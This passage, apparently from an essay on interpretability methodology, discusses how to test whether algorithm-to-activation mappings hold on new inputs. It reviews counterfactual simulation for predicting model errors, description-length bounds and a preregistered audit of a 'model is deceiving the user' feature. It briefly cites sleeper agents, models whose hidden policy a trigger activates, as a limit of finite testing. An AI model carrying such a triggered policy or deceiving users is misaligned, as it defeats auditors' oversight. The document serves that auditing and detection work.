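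The example also suggests that test inputs can be close to the data used to fit the mapping, as long as they separate properties that occurred together in that data. The input (0,1) differs from (0,0) in only one digit, but it exposes the mistake, and more runs on (0,0) and (1,1) never would. Suppose an auditor thinks that a feature tracks whether a prompt mentions an audit, but all the prompts she used that mention one are also formal. She should test the feature on casual prompts that mention an audit and on formal ones that don't.

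No finite list of tests is enough by itself to show that a mapping will hold on new inputs. For any network and any list of inputs, we can describe another network that behaves identically on every input on the list and differently on the next one. Sleeper agents, models with a hidden policy that a trigger activates, are a practical example. A mapping fitted and tested without the trigger may correctly describe how such a model handles ordinary prompts but be useless once the trigger appears.

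A failed prediction is therefore ambiguous too. The mapping may have been wrong from the start, or the model may have switched to another method. A researcher can reduce this ambiguity by saying beforehand which inputs her claim covers.

### Predicting when a model will be wrong

Equivalent algorithms give the same answers when they work properly, so we can't tell them apart by predicting correct answers, but we may learn more from their mistakes. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly after they altered a task.

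One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price is between a lower and an upper bound. They used ordinary prompts, such as questions about prices in dollars, to locate the variables of an algorithm in the model. They then made changes that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign or, in the name-completion task, changing the language of the names. Changes like these made the models less accurate.

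Huang and colleagues took their algorithms for the tasks from earlier researchers, who had proposed and checked them. For some of the more open-ended tasks, these algorithms covered only part of what the model does. The team located the variables using distributed alignment search with a linear map.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model's answer really comes from the variable that should produce it. Suppose the model says "yes" to a question about lira. We copy the variable's coordinates from that run into runs on several dollar questions that we have already checked, and see whether the model still says "yes". With k dollar questions, a simple version of the score is

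score = (1/k) Σ p(original answer | variable from the new question, everything else from checked question i)

If the probabilities of "yes" are 0.9, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.9, the score is their average, 0.9, and we predict that the original answer was right. If the score is 0.4, the "yes" probably came from something else in the prompt, so we should trust the answer less. A second method, value probing, measures how close the activations are to the boundary between two values of the variable.

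Huang and colleagues compared their two methods with the model's confidence in its answers and with linear probes trained to predict correctness from activations at conventional places, such as the last word of the prompt. They measured success by AUC-ROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. The two methods did about as well as confidence scores, or slightly better, on ordinary prompts and clearly outperformed the existing methods on altered ones. Counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

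This is good evidence that the variables have some content, since researchers located them on one kind of prompt and used them to learn something about another. The comparison with probes matters because probes also have access to the activations. If the probes had done equally well, we would have had no reason to credit the algorithm.

Counterfactual simulation checks only whether the model's answer follows from the variable. If the model wrongly represents a price of 12 as lying between 15 and 18, copying the coordinates into other runs will produce the same wrong "yes", and that answer will get a high score. The method is better at detecting when a model has stopped using an algorithm than when it has made a mistake while using it.

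The average improvement also doesn't show that each algorithm is the right one, because a rival might have predicted the model's mistakes just as well. We could find out by repeating the procedure with a rival algorithm and a map of the same kind. This is worth doing because success on new inputs doesn't rule out a parasite feature. The map that made a review's topic control its sentiment worked on new nouns and adjectives. However, it poorly predicts what the model does when nobody intervenes, since it implies that Llama normally reads reviews of food as negative.

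The parasitic carry variable is harder to catch because its algorithm gives the right sums. If Llama uses this variable to carry, the variable should tend to have the wrong value when an answer is wrong by exactly 10. Llama gets nearly all two-digit sums right, so a researcher would need harder sums to collect enough mistakes.

### Patches and short descriptions

A researcher can always repair a mapping after a failed prediction. The toy network's table had no row for an illegible file, but we could add one, and then another if the mapping fails on the next input. By the theorem, some contrived mapping fits all the data whenever the network and the algorithm give the same answers, so fitting all the data is no evidence for a mapping.

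But we could build that mapping only by working out the answers beforehand, as with Aaronson's waterfall. A prediction is evidence for a mapping only if the researcher chose the mapping without using the result.

Every patch also makes the mapping longer, and we can calculate why that matters. Suppose we can write down an algorithm and its map in k bits. There are at most 2ᵏ descriptions of that length. If a description is wrong about at least a share ε of inputs, the chance that it fits n randomly chosen inputs is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance that any description this bad fits them all is therefore at most

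2ᵏ(1 − ε)ⁿ

The chance that any 100-bit description with an error rate of 1% or more fits all 10,000 inputs is at most about 3 in 100 trillion. If a description that short fits them all, it is almost certainly right about more than 99% of similar inputs. With 200 bits, the same formula gives an upper limit far above 1, so we have no guarantee.

When we measure the length of an explanation, we have to count the map as well as the algorithm. The lying program is short, but the table that aligned it with the toy network needed a separate entry for each combination of inputs. Length also depends on which terms our language treats as basic, as Goodman's example of "grue" shows.

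The calculation may also help explain why contrived maps do well on new examples. With the 1.28 million examples that Sutter and colleagues used in the equality tasks, the same formula can cover descriptions of more than 18,000 bits, enough for a fairly elaborate map. But the formula applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as the original ones, which excludes prompts in lira, and it doesn't show whether the network itself uses the variables.

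Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a broader reason to look for short descriptions by connecting understanding with compression. For example, we can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions with an equation and its starting conditions, which also let us predict later positions. Not every compression helps us understand, since a zip file is usually no clearer than the original. But the world contains regularities, training data reflects them, and a network generalises to the extent that it learns them.

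Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that the principles that let us describe a task briefly may be the ones an effective learner uses to solve it. They also cite suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalise as algorithmic methods gradually replace memorised answers.

These are reasons to try simple algorithms first, not to assume that the simplest one is correct. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, a network may instead memorise some answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. A simple algorithm would then misdescribe the network, even if it predicted the network's behaviour well enough to be useful.

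They therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it gives for each layer match the model's activations. This is a sensible way to distinguish a correct account from one that is only useful for prediction. But we need a mapping to compare the explanation's states, such as "deceptive", with activations, such as (0.2, 0.8), and if we can choose that mapping freely, the original problem returns.

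Prediction can't completely remove that problem, because it favours one mapping over another only where they imply different results. Two mappings that agree about every input and every intervention will always do equally well. An auditor who wants to change the model, and not just be warned about its behaviour, also needs to know that the predictions come from the part she plans to change.

### A test written down in advance

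Researchers in other fields sometimes preregister a study by recording their hypothesis and method of analysis before they see the results. An auditor could do the same for a feature label. Suppose she has labelled a direction "the model is deceiving the user", and two rival labels are "the text is about deception" and "the model's statement is false". She can choose prompts to which some of these labels apply and others don't.

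| Prompt | Deceiving the user | Text about deception | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model hides an answer it gave correctly elsewhere, and nobody mentions lying | active | inactive | active |
| The model accurately summarises a novel about a fraud | inactive | active | inactive |
| The model repeats a mistake that it makes in every context | inactive | inactive | active |

Her record should contain at least the following:

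- The exact direction, the layer, and the level of activation that counts as "active", none of which she may change later.
- The prompts the claim covers, such as English conversations of up to a certain length, and how she will choose the test prompts. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the feature's activations would write them.
- A way to decide whether the model is deceiving someone that doesn't rely on the feature. For example, she could check whether the model gives the right answer when it has no reason to hide it.
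- What the model should do when nobody intervenes, and how its answers should change if she removes the feature or copies it from another prompt.
- The comparisons the feature has to beat. These could include a classifier that reads only the text, and the best direction that an equally long search finds in a network with random weights.
- The results that would count against the label. With 50 prompts in each row of the table, she might abandon it if the feature is active on fewer than 40 in the first row or on more than 10 in either of the others.

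If the feature is active throughout the third row, "the model's statement is false" may be a better label. But she would have chosen that label after seeing the results, so she would need new prompts to test it.
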